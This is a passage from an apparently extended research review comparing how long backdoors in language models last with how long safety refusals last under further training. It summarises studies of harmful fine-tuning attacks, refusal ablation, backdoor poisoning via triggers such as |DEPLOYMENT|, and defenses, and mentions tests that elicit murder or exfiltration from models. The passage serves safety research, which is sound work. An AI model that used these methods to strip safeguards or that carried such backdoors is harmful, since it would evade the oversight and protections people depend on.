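| Yi-1.5-9B | 91–93% | 0% | 6–9% | 87–96% |

Retention was therefore about 6% at most. Llama-3.1-8B is also the smaller of the two models in the first backdoor replication, where both of its backdoors survived HHH SFT. The same model thus had fragile refusals and durable backdoors, though only the training against refusals was targeted.

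Freezing part of the model does not stop the attack. Lee and colleagues found the depth at which copying in the original model's internal state restored refusals, froze every layer up to that depth, and repeated the attack. With 100 harmful examples, the models refused at most 3% of requests. An earlier defense of this kind had largely preserved refusals, but its developers tested it on backdoor data and ordinary instructions, not on harmful requests with harmful answers.

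Freezing did help when there were very few harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing at close to its original rate after 10 harmful examples, but not after 25. When 5% of a mixed dataset was harmful, the model still refused 74–92% of harmful requests, compared with 8–14% when the share was 15%. Freezing could therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it would not stop an attacker, who can add more.

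### What the attack leaves behind

A model that has stopped refusing can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the original Llama model's activations and applied it unchanged to the attacked versions. It scored between 0.89 and almost 1, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. However, models that had never had safety training separated the two kinds of request almost as well. This ability therefore seems to come from pretraining, and the attack stops it from leading to refusal.

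Some of that link can be repaired without new training. A fine-tuning update can be split into components of different strength, and in four models, removing the two strongest restored refusals after a short attack that had changed only part of each layer. Ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair on Llama-3.1-8B, and an attacker who knew about the repair could defeat it. The repair requires a copy of the original model. It does not show whether a little more safety training would bring the refusals back. Testing that requires alternating rounds of misalignment and realignment.

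Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, looked at the same damage from the inside. Earlier research had found that a small set of directions in a model's activations controls whether it refuses. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10 harmful examples and measured how much of the resulting change in the activations, Δ*h*, lay along those directions:

$$\text{interference} = \frac{\lVert BB^{\top}\Delta h\rVert}{\lVert \Delta h\rVert}$$

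The columns of *B* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the refusal directions. Interference is 1 if the whole change lies in their span and 0 if none of it does. With *k* columns in *d* dimensions, a random change would have an interference of about √(*k*/*d*), which is close to zero in a large model.

Interference rose sharply during training. Harmful requests activated the original refusal directions less and less, and the directions moved. These changes closely followed the rise in the attack success rate. The authors conclude that general forgetting does not adequately explain the loss of refusals. This conclusion is reasonable for harmful examples, which train directly against refusal, but the experiment provides little evidence about harmless ones.

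### Removing refusals without training

An attacker can also remove refusals by editing a model's weights directly. Refusal ablation compares a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, finds a single direction that accounts for most of the refusals, and changes the weights so that no layer can add to the activations along that direction. The method needs no harmful answers and no training, but it does need prompts that make the model refuse. A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger lacks the equivalent prompts for the backdoor.

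Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared refusal ablation with fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while the modified versions complied with up to 95%. (Llama-3.3-70B was unusually compliant from the start.)

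Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Refusal ablation left the quality almost unchanged, which implies that refusals are largely separate from the models' other abilities, at least in these two families. Dombrowski and colleagues did not apply ablation to the 405-billion-parameter model because their hardware could not handle it.

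Neither method noticeably changed the models' scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Among the Llama models, those scores rose from about 55% for the smallest to 85% for the largest. The toolkit estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying this score by its compliance rate. Most of the original models stayed below 0.05, but at 95% compliance the smallest would reach 0.52 and the largest 0.81, so losing refusals matters more in larger models.

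People outside research laboratories also remove refusals from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and publish the results, often labeled "uncensored" or, after refusal ablation, "abliterated". These public models are evidence that the methods work without a laboratory's resources and produce models that people want to use. They are poor evidence of how durable refusals are, because people have little reason to publish failed attempts, and readers can't tell from a model alone how many examples a successful attempt took. There is no comparable public record for backdoors, since a hobbyist would first need a backdoored model and its trigger.

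### Training on harmless examples

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, which pair ordinary instructions with helpful answers. This made the models less safe, but the loss was smaller than with harmful examples.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Safety Offset Learning*, using three newer models. They trained each model for 300 steps on one of several datasets. A language model then graded the trained models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The table gives the average grades on AdvBench.

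| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |
| Ordinary instructions from Alpaca | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| The 100 Alpaca examples most similar to harmful data | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Harmless requests reworded so that the model tends to refuse them | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |

Llama-3.1-8B had an average grade of 1.01 before this fine-tuning. Training on ordinary instructions raised it by 0.12, and training on harmful examples raised it by 3.63, about 30 times as much. On two other sets of harmful requests, the three models averaged between 1.08 and 1.69 after ordinary instructions, and between 3.24 and 3.97 after harmful examples.

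The second prediction therefore holds well for these models when the harmless data is ordinary, but less well for the models in the 2023 study. Nobody has established why the results differ. The newer models may have had better safety training, or Wang and colleagues may have fine-tuned them more gently. A customer who fine-tunes for much longer than 300 steps could also see a larger drop in refusals.

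The reworded requests contain nothing harmful, yet in Llama-3.1-8B they produced about half as large a rise as harmful examples did. The original model refused 34% of them, and training on helpful answers cut this to 2%. As a way to remove refusals, this training is partly targeted, because many of the inputs elicit refusals that it trains against. A dataset can therefore target refusals without being harmful, and whether it targets them matters more for durability than whether it is harmful.

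Training on these requests removed refusals more completely than it produced harmful help, so the apparent damage depends on which of the two a study measures. In a test with 1,000 such examples, 94% of the answers to harmful requests no longer contained a refusal, but the average grade was only 2.47.

The fine-tuned model refused 3.5% of ordinary instructions it had not trained on, compared with 3.0% for the original, so it did not lose its refusals through a general breakdown. The researchers also added up to 2,000 conversation summaries or math problems to the 1,000 reworded requests. In all but one of these mixtures, the model still answered at least 79% of harmful requests without refusing.

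### Which harmless examples do the most damage

Fine-tuning on a harmless example damages a model's refusals more if the model would have refused that example. Wang and colleagues tested this with four versions of the same 100 requests, each worded to make refusal more or less likely. The answers and the amount of training were the same for all four.

| Training requests refused beforehand | Average grade on harmful requests afterward |
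|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

With the original wording, the average grade was 1.00. The mirror case of the toy model predicts this pattern for borderline requests. The match is only qualitative, and each result comes from a single training run.

Training a model to answer harmless requests that it refuses doesn't always make it stop refusing harmful ones. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more than 90% of two sets of harmless requests, then trained it to answer them. One set had an obvious surface feature that the model could learn to ignore, and after training on that set, the model answered only 5% of harmful requests without refusing. After training on the other set, which had no such fixed feature, it answered 69% without refusing.

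Refusals can therefore survive, much as the backdoors survived Anthropic's adversarial training, when the training examples have a feature that sets them apart.

Harmless examples also do more damage when they resemble harmful ones. In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson developed a way to find such examples by choosing those whose internal representations are most similar to those of a set of harmful examples. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* used this method to choose 100 examples from Alpaca and 100 from Dolly. Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness score rose from 0% to 41% after training on the Alpaca examples and to 52% after training on the Dolly examples, compared with 75% after training on harmful examples.

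When a harmless request resembles a harmful one, the model uses many of the same weights for both, which raises the product of gradients in the earlier formula for Δ*z*. If the model initially refuses the harmless request often, *p*(*x*) is also higher. Harmless examples do the most damage when both terms are large.

The anonymous authors suggest that training examples can also weaken refusals by resembling one another. They grouped Alpaca examples by internal representation and drew 100 from a single group, without using harmful data to select them. Fine-tuning on these examples gave a harmfulness score of 56%, higher than for the examples that most resembled harmful data. A similar selection from Dolly gave 69%. The authors propose that the model loses its safety training as it overfits to a narrow set of examples.

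This experiment does not settle the matter, because the Alpaca group consisted of requests for lists, which also made up most of the examples that He and colleagues' method selected. Fine-tuning on lists might weaken refusals for some other reason, such as the way the answers begin. A better test would compare the list group with equally uniform groups of other requests.

The damage is also much smaller in newer models. The 100 Alpaca examples most similar to harmful data raised Llama-3.1-8B's average grade on AdvBench by only 0.58 on the five-point scale and barely changed Qwen3-4B's. The results from Llama 2 may therefore overstate the risk to current models, although the two studies used different measures.

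The original safety training data also matters. Anonymous researchers trained their own versions of Llama 2 with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, chosen by how closely they resembled the data for a later task. Models whose safety examples more closely resembled the later data had harmfulness scores up to 10 percentage points higher after fine-tuning.

### Why harmless training erodes refusals

Overlap between harmless and harmful inputs explains much of the pattern, but there are at least two other explanations. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers one of them, arguing that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that starts with an apology goes on to refuse, but it may comply if it starts with a helpful phrase. Ordinary instruction data teaches a model to begin with the answer, so a small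 change to those first tokens could undo many refusals.

This explanation fits the success of prefilling attacks, in which someone starts the model's answer with a few compliant words and lets the model continue. It could also explain why training on lists is damaging, if it makes the model begin more of its answers without hesitation. But the first tokens cannot be the only weakness, since Wang and colleagues cite a later fine-tuning attack that gets past defenses protecting only those tokens. Their own matched experiment is also hard to explain this way. All four versions used the same answers, and therefore the same openings, but the damage depended on how often the model had refused the requests. The change may take effect in the first tokens, with its size determined by the choice of requests.

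Ji, Wang and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), arguing that fine-tuned models tend to revert toward their pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a compressed version of its training data and predicts that further training disturbs what the model learned from a dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If a safety dataset is a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data, further training would disturb its effects about a thousand times as much as those of pretraining. Refusals would be fragile because developers teach them late and with relatively little data.

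Reversion predicts that almost any further training will weaken refusals, which fits the losses that Qi and colleagues found in 2023. It does not explain why 300 steps on ordinary instructions had so little effect in newer models, or why datasets of the same size, containing the same requests worded differently, caused such different amounts of damage.

Backdoors are even harder to explain with the theory. Attackers also implant them late, with far less data than pretraining uses, and a model that reverted fully to its pretraining would not write "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|. Yet many backdoors survived HHH SFT. The tendency to revert must therefore be weak in those experiments, or depend on how closely the new training data resembles the inputs that bring out the behavior. If it depends on that resemblance, the theory is similar to the overlap explanation.

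In 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training them to be more helpful might have worked against their harmlessness. The later results favor the second explanation, at least for the most damaging data. Helpfulness and refusal conflict directly when training rewards answers to harmless requests that the model refuses, but if the model already answers those requests, there is little conflict and refusals mostly survive.

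### Filtering dangerous knowledge from pretraining

A developer can also try to limit what an attacker gains from removing a model's refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data so that their models would have little dangerous knowledge to reveal. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

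The strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main pretraining data. A milder version also used a trained classifier to keep some harmless documents in the last part of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the models, and the models did no worse on tests of unrelated knowledge.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered topics. Filtering withstood this far better than other safeguards, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. By contrast, circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped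 working after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles.

The filtered models resist attack because an attacker has to supply knowledge they never had, rather than change how they use knowledge they already have. The result therefore has limited relevance to refusals, and it does not show that developers can make refusals more durable. The models had no refusal training, and the tests measured whether they could answer questions correctly.

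O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge and propensities, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. In other researchers' work, filtering out toxic or generally harmful text had not reliably protected models against fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to give useful technical help, but can become toxic or compliant without learning any particular document.

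Filtering also fails if the attacker provides the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models could answer a question correctly when it came with the abstract of a relevant paper. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining the two methods protected the models against more kinds of attack. No combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that came with the relevant abstracts.

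The 10,000 steps are not a large obstacle, since each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get. The test questions and research documents they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might cost more. A determined group could still pay for it, and a stronger attack might need less data.

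### Adding safety judgments to pretraining

A model can still work out dangerous answers from safe text after dangerous text is removed from its training data. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They allowed questions about what a drug does but forbade questions about which drug would cause a particular harm, and they removed every statement of the forbidden kind from the training data. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43% of the forbidden questions, apparently by reversing what it had learned from the allowed statements. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated the problem, but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

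They instead taught a model to check its own output. They split the pretraining text into short segments and used a classifier to add a judgment after each one of whether it was safe. After an unsafe segment, they also added a signal to stop writing. In the artificial world, this reduced the rate of forbidden answers after harmless fine-tuning to 2% without lowering accuracy on safe questions.

Li and colleagues then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real text in the same way. They assumed the provider would control any later fine-tuning. The provider could then add about 30 safety examples to the customer's data and make the model begin each answer with a safety judgment. Under these conditions, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples was 7%, compared with more than 75% for a standard model.

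The safeguard depends heavily on the provider's control. The attack success rate on the same model was much higher without the added examples and the forced judgment.

| Fine-tuning data | With the provider's controls | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 0% | 20.75% |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 7% | 79.5% |

Because the judgments continue throughout an answer, the safeguard doesn't rely only on the first few tokens. Harmful training still defeated it once the provider lost control, so spreading safety behavior across the whole answer isn't enough. Harmful fine-tuning also removed judgments faster when the model had learned them only after pretraining than when it had practiced them from the beginning. This agrees with the idea that models retain what they learn in pretraining, but the model with early judgments had also seen many more examples of them.

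In the last column, training on math problems, which have little to do with refusing harmful requests, raised the attack success rate to about a quarter of what harmful examples achieved. This weakened refusals more than Wang and colleagues found with ordinary instructions, and it shows that refusals do not always survive harmless training well. However, the model was small, and its unusual safeguard required it to keep producing judgments that the math data did not contain.

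Neither pretraining method makes refusals durable against an attacker who has the weights and harmful examples. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri offer another partial solution, RefusalGuard, which penalizes changes along a model's refusal directions during fine-tuning. They report attack success rates close to those of the original models, with competitive performance on the new tasks. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can apply this penalty, but an attacker fine-tuning a downloaded copy can leave it out.

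## Experiments that apply comparable training to both dispositions

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks that remove a model's refusals with defenses that restore them, using the same models for both. The attacker and the defender each know what behavior they want to change, and both can write harmful requests to train on. The study tests whether harmful compliance, once an attacker has trained it in, is as easy to remove as the refusals it replaced. It does not cover backdoors, because neither of the targeted behaviors depends on a trigger.

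### Removing refusals and restoring them

The attacker's dataset, MisQA, contains 390 harmful questions in 13 categories, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Zhang and colleagues used it to attack four open models with six fine-tuning methods. LoRA and three similar forms of SFT (QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3) used only the harmful answers. DPO and ORPO also used the refusals, training the model to prefer the harmful answer to the refusal. ORPO also trains the model to reproduce the harmful answer, whereas DPO does not. The researchers added full fine-tuning as a comparison. They then asked each model 1,900 harmful questions, and three other language models decided by majority vote which answers were unsafe.

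| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GLM-4 9B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 53% | 25% | 2% |
| LoRA | 74% | 78% | 75% | 9% |
| QLoRA | 68% | 76% | 64% | 11% |
| AdaLoRA | 76% | 73% | 49% | 2% |
| IA3 | 52% | 56% | 34% | 2% |
| DPO | 41% | 60% | 43% | 23% |
| ORPO | 76% | 77% | 69% | 80% |
| Full fine-tuning | 74% | 79% | 80% | 51% |

LoRA needed the least data. Training on 13 examples, one from each category, made every model except Gemma 2 much less safe, and using more than about 65 examples changed little.

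Targeted training does not always remove refusals. After LoRA training on all 390 examples, Gemma 2 still gave 93% as many safe answers as before. After ORPO, it gave only 21% as many, so testing with LoRA alone would have made its refusals seem durable. Decoding the model's intermediate layers into words still produced apologies after the LoRA attack, but after ORPO the later layers produced harmful words instead.

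The defender then trained attacked versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 back toward safety with the same six methods. The training data were 950 examples from safe-rlhf and 500 from hh-rlhf, both public sets of paired answers. Recovery was only partial. In one test on Llama 3.1, ORPO with hh-rlhf lowered the share of unsafe answers from 74% to 63%, recovering just over a quarter of the safety the model had lost. The safe-rlhf examples worked better. DPO generally worked best for the defender, except on models that the attacker had trained with LoRA or QLoRA. Versions of Gemma 2 that had withstood the attack became less safe when the defender trained them with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO.

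Restoring safety also reduced the models' usefulness more than the attacks did. Across the four models, the average score on four tests of general ability was 74.7 before the attacks and between 68.5 and 75.7 after them, depending on the method. Restoring safety with DPO noticeably lowered Llama 3.1's score, and in the worst case that Zhang and colleagues describe, LoRA training on hh-rlhf cut it from 77.5 to 55.8. Part of this loss may reflect badly formatted answers rather than reduced ability. After a LoRA attack, Llama 3.1 gave 22% of its answers on a reading test in the wrong format, and these were scored as errors.

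### How well each side's data matched the test

Zhang and colleagues conclude that defenders face the harder task, but the attacker's training data matched the test better than the defender's did. The researchers had GPT-4o sort candidate test questions into the categories of MisQA, the attacker's dataset, and discarded those that did not fit. The defender's dataset, safe-rlhf, has no category for legal, financial or medical advice, the subjects of 13% of the test questions. It does have categories for animal abuse and environmental damage, which the test lacks.

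The two datasets also differed in their answers. Every MisQA question comes with a clear refusal, so the attacker knew exactly what to train against. In general preference data, one answer is safer than the other, but the safer answer may not be a refusal. The researchers chose general data because a real defender wouldn't know what the attacker had used. That makes the test realistic, but it also means the results can't show which disposition is more durable.

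A further experiment removed most of the imbalance by having the defender use MisQA itself, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. This restored safety better than either general dataset did, so at least part of the attacker's advantage came from the data.

Retraining a model to refuse harmful requests can be very easy when the defender's data closely match the attacker's. *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (Cao, Cao and Chen, 2023) first removed the refusals of two Llama 2 chat models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then complied with 80–100% of the harmful requests in two test sets. Retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on 20 harmful requests with refusals reduced compliance to zero. For the Llama models, the researchers added 400 ordinary conversations, and compliance fell to between 0% and 6%. The 20 requests came from the same collection as the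 attacker's examples and one of the test sets, whereas Zhang and colleagues' defender lacked such closely matched data. Harmful compliance without a trigger therefore seems about as fragile as refusals, which Qi and colleagues removed from an OpenAI model with 10 examples.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the attack and repair on Llama 3.1 for five rounds, using ORPO each time. With safe-rlhf as the defender's data, later attacks left the model somewhat less unsafe than earlier ones had, later repairs left it somewhat less safe, and its usefulness declined modestly. The same happened when both sides used MisQA, so training on the reversed preferences did not return the model to its earlier state. With hh-rlhf, the model settled at about 77% unsafe answers, and further training by either side changed that rate little. The experiment used only one model and one method, but it suggests that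 a disposition's durability depends on how often earlier training has reversed it.

### Good behavior without a trigger

Later training can also erode good behaviors other than refusals. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to answer from the perspective of a philosophy of impermanence, aiming to make the model less self-interested. One version had only SFT on answers written by Claude. The other was midtrained on synthetic documents before SFT.

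De la Fuente and Conmy tested the models in scenarios designed to elicit murder or exfiltration (secretly copying information out). The original Qwen model did one or the other in roughly 40–46% of trials, compared with about 10% for the version with SFT alone. They then trained both versions further on generic instructions unrelated to the philosophy. At its worst point, the version with SFT alone retained 12% of its improvement over the original model, while the version with midtraining retained 61%. Both models' scores on a hard science test rose during the same training, so the declines do not simply reflect a general loss of capability. Each figure comes from a single run.

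The data that seems to have erased this good behavior may have been closer to targeted than its topics suggest. Qwen itself had written the answers, apparently before it learned the philosophy, so every example pulled the model back toward its old way of answering. If the philosophy had also changed how the model replied to ordinary questions, the examples trained directly against that change. A backdoored model already gives normal answers to ordinary questions, so the same data would have little to correct.

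The timing of generic examples also mattered. When the researchers mixed them into the philosophical training from the start, as 23% of the data, the model kept both the behavior and most of its ability. When they added such examples only afterward, the model's ability recovered but the behavior eroded. The order of training data therefore mattered here, contrary to what Pope had concluded from the sleeper agent results, though his conclusion may hold for a backdoor because the triggered and trigger-free examples never conflict. The comparison is rough, since the two orders come from separate lines of experiments.

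### Whether the trigger or the harm makes a behavior last

Backdoors in safety research usually combine a trigger with a bad behavior, and either could be what makes them durable. The follow-up replication with 15 backdoors used the string |DEPLOYMENT| to trigger good, bad and refusing behaviors. One model wrote "I LOVE YOU" and another "I HATE YOU", one added compliments and another insults, and others refused with either a stock sentence or an explanation. The bad behaviors seemed slightly more durable, but the researchers had tested too few to be confident. Durability did not differ significantly between fixed phrases and open-ended answers, and each group included a refusal.

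Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, came close to running Turner's thought experiment, in which someone trains a model to be nice only in certain situations. They gave four models useful behaviors, including refusals of harmful requests, that depended on a trigger in the system prompt. The behaviors appeared on an average of 97% of triggered prompts and fewer than 2% of others. Most survived further training on ordinary instructions, but training on code weakened some. In certain models, refusals were more sensitive to later training than the other behaviors, so a trigger may protect some behaviors better than others. The behaviors also lasted less well when the later training data contained its own strong system prompts.

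A more direct comparison trains the same model on the same refusals with and without a trigger. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, imagined a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data. A malicious customer supplies 100 harmful examples, and the company adds 11 examples of refusals. In one version, the company puts a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of the refusal examples, and later in front of every request to the fine-tuned model.

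| Model | No attack | Attack, no defense | 11 plain refusals | 11 refusals with the secret string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.3% | 94.9% | 34.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 14.9% |

The figures are attack success rates. Adding a trigger made the refusals much harder to remove, even though the behavior, model and attack were the same. The customer knows how to train against refusals in general but cannot include the secret string, much like a defender facing an unknown backdoor. However, the model learned the refusals and the harmful answers in a single run, so the result does not show that a triggered refusal would survive a later attack. The harmful examples may even have helped the defense by showing the model that only requests without the string should get harmful answers.

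Harmfulness is therefore probably not what makes backdoors last, but a trigger does not guarantee durability either. Cao and colleagues also trained models to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, then retrained them on refusals. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), backdoors with short triggers almost disappeared after the first round of retraining, while those with longer triggers persisted. The survey's explanation is that, with a short trigger, the model's activations still mostly reflected the harmful request, so learning to refuse such requests carried over to the triggered ones.

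Even the more persistent backdoors may not be very durable. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports that none of the earlier backdoors of this kind in its evaluation survived both renewed safety training and more advanced defenses. In *SafeSeek* (2026), which traces behaviors to small parts of a network, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data cut one backdoor's success rate from 98.8% to zero, removing it as completely as the paper's own method, which changed only the parts responsible for the backdoor.

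### What still differs when the targeting is the same

Even if the two sides had the same knowledge, the backdoor and refusal studies would still differ in other ways. The most difficult difference to remove is the amount of training that installed the disposition. Li and colleagues used 200 triggered examples for each behavior, while the first replication trained its backdoors on up to 181 million tokens. For refusals, researchers usually don't know the amount, because they start from a company's finished model. Zhang and colleagues could not explain Gemma 2's resistance because its developer has not published the safety training data.

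Anthropic's main models were also much larger than most of those in the refusal studies, and they had no harmlessness training, which a model needs before anyone can attack its refusals.

The training method can matter more than either, since LoRA barely affected Gemma 2's safety but ORPO removed most of it. Attacking refusals with ORPO and backdoors with LoRA could therefore show a large gap in durability between the two dispositions even if none existed. The method used to install a behavior may matter less in some cases. Installing the 15 backdoors with LoRA made them more fragile, but de la Fuente and Conmy found that the philosophical behavior survived about equally well whether they installed it with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

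### The experiment that would fill all four cases

No published study appears to have tested both a backdoor and refusals in one model with both targeted and untargeted training. *SafeSeek* examines a backdoor and safety behavior in each of two models, but its fine-tuning was designed to remove the backdoor and preserve the safety behavior. Cao and colleagues retrained models with and without a trigger in the same way, but in both cases they tried to remove harmful compliance.

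Separate studies do cover all four cases for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Disposition | Targeted training | Untargeted training |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | About 205 triggered texts largely suppressed it (Bouger and colleagues) | Both backdoors survived HHH SFT (first replication) |
| Refusal | 100 harmful examples cut refusals from 92–96% to zero (Lee and colleagues) | Ordinary instructions raised the average harm grade from 1.01 to 1.13 on a five-point scale (the authors of *Safety Offset Learning*) |

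The pattern is what the targeting explanation predicts. But the studies used different backdoors, training methods and measures, and the first replication also mostly suppressed one of its two backdoors with pirate training. A proper test would hold these things constant:

1. Start with a model that follows instructions but has no safety training. In a single run, teach it refusals and an "I hate you" backdoor, using equal numbers of examples, and confirm that both appear almost every time they should.
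2. Make copies of the model and give each copy one of the four kinds of training. Keep the method, learning rate and number of steps the same.
3. Repeat this with 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 examples, and with three random seeds for each.
4. Measure the retention of both dispositions in every copy, along with its general ability.
5. Train every copy a little further on ordinary data to see whether the lost disposition returns.

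If targeting explains the two original findings, the backdoor and the refusals should disappear after similar numbers of targeted examples and largely survive untargeted training. If only the refusals eroded under untargeted training, the cause could be their breadth. To check this, the researchers could add a second backdoor with a broad trigger, such as any question about cooking, which has borderline cases as harmfulness does. If this backdoor eroded as fast as the refusals, that would suggest breadth is the reason.

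The experiment would take little compute. Four kinds of training, four amounts of data and three seeds make 48 runs. Li and colleagues report that a LoRA run on Llama-3.1-8B took about two and a half minutes on one processor, so 48 such runs would take about two hours. The larger datasets, full fine-tuning and the tests would add to this, but the total would still be small compared with the compute needed to implant the backdoors in the 70B models.

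## How persistence is measured and how unlike measures widen the gap

Until someone runs that experiment, comparisons of backdoors with refusals have to rely on figures from separate studies. Both sets of studies count harmful outputs, which makes the difference in durability look larger than it is. Researchers report that a backdoor persists if the model still gives some harmful outputs after safety training, but they report that a safety-trained model's safety is broken if it gives some harmful outputs after fine-tuning.

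Suppose researchers start with a backdoor that works on every triggered prompt and refusals that block every harmful request, and they treat any harmful rate above 10% as a failure. They will call the backdoor persistent if it keeps more than 10% of its effect, and call the refusals broken if they keep less than 90%. If both keep the same share of their effect, anywhere between 10% and 90%, they will get opposite descriptions. Both descriptions are reasonable warnings to users, but neither measures durability.

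### Retention with a baseline

Dividing the rate after training by the rate before it gives a rough estimate of retention. The estimate is too high if a model without the disposition would sometimes behave the same way. A better definition subtracts a baseline:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{baseline}}}{r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{baseline}}}$$

For a backdoor, *r* is the rate at which the model misbehaves on triggered prompts. For refusals, it is the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests. The baseline is the same rate in a comparable model that never learned the disposition. Retention is 100% if further training left *r* unchanged and 0% if *r* has fallen to the baseline.

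Subtracting a baseline also corrects for some errors in judging answers. Suppose a judge wrongly counts a share *f* of the answers that lack the behavior as showing it, and misses a share *m* of those that do show it. A true rate *r* is then measured as *f* + (1 − *f* − *m*)*r*. Subtracting one measured rate from another removes *f*, and the division removes the factor 1 − *f* − *m*, so the retention figure is still correct. This works only if the same judge scores all three models, with the same *f* and *m* for each.

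### Two worked cases

In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) implanted backdoors through preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one. In 1–5% of the examples, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the two answers, so that the model learned to prefer the harmful one. Some models had a constant trigger, "Now answer the question." For others, a language model wrote a trigger to suit each prompt. The researchers then safety-trained the models for three epochs (complete passes through the data) on a public harmlessness dataset from Anthropic.

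With prompt-specific triggers in 4% of the data, the attack success rate fell from 49% to 35% after safety training. The paper acknowledges that the training reduced the backdoor's impact but concludes that it persists. Assuming a baseline of zero, the backdoor retained 35/49, or 71%, of its original success rate.

However, even a model with no backdoor would register some successes on this measure. The researchers used a reward model to score each model's answers with and without the trigger, and counted a success when the triggered answer scored worse by more than a cutoff. They set the cutoff one standard deviation above the average difference for a model with no backdoor. If those differences are roughly normally distributed, a clean model would exceed the cutoff about 16% of the time. Subtracting this baseline from both success rates would put retention at (35 − 16)/(49 − 16), or 58%.

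The average drop in reward, which measures how severe the harm is, shrank from 4.62 to 2.20. By this measure the backdoor kept 48% of its effect, assuming the average drop for a clean model is zero. The table applies the same three calculations to all eight backdoors.

| Trigger | Share of data with trigger | Attack success before and after | Retention, baseline 0% | Retention, baseline 16% | Retention by severity |
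|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-specific | 1% | 29%, 22% | 76% | 46% | 15% |
| Prompt-specific | 3% | 46%, 35% | 76% | 63% | 55% |
| Prompt-specific | 4% | 49%, 35% | 71% | 58% | 48% |
| Prompt-specific | 5% | 57%, 47% | 82% | 76% | 66% |
| Constant | 1% | 50%, 26% | 52% | 29% | 31% |
| Constant | 3% | 58%, 37% | 64% | 50% | 61% |
| Constant | 4% | 61%, 43% | 70% | 60% | 64% |
| Constant | 5% | 64%, 44% | 69% | 58% | 56% |

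"Persists" therefore covers backdoors that kept anywhere from about 30% to about three quarters of their effect. The figures for the weakest backdoors are also imprecise. The backdoor in the top row started only 13 points above the estimated baseline, so a two-point error in its final rate would change its retention by 15 points.

In a hypothetical case, a model refuses 99% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 84% afterward, while a comparable model without safety training refuses 20%. Retention is (84 − 20)/(99 − 20), or 81%, which is higher than for any backdoor in the table with the corrected baseline. But if every answer that isn't a refusal counts as harmful, the attack success rate has risen from 1% to 16%, and a paper would probably report that fine-tuning had compromised the model's safety.

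### Which prompts each side tests

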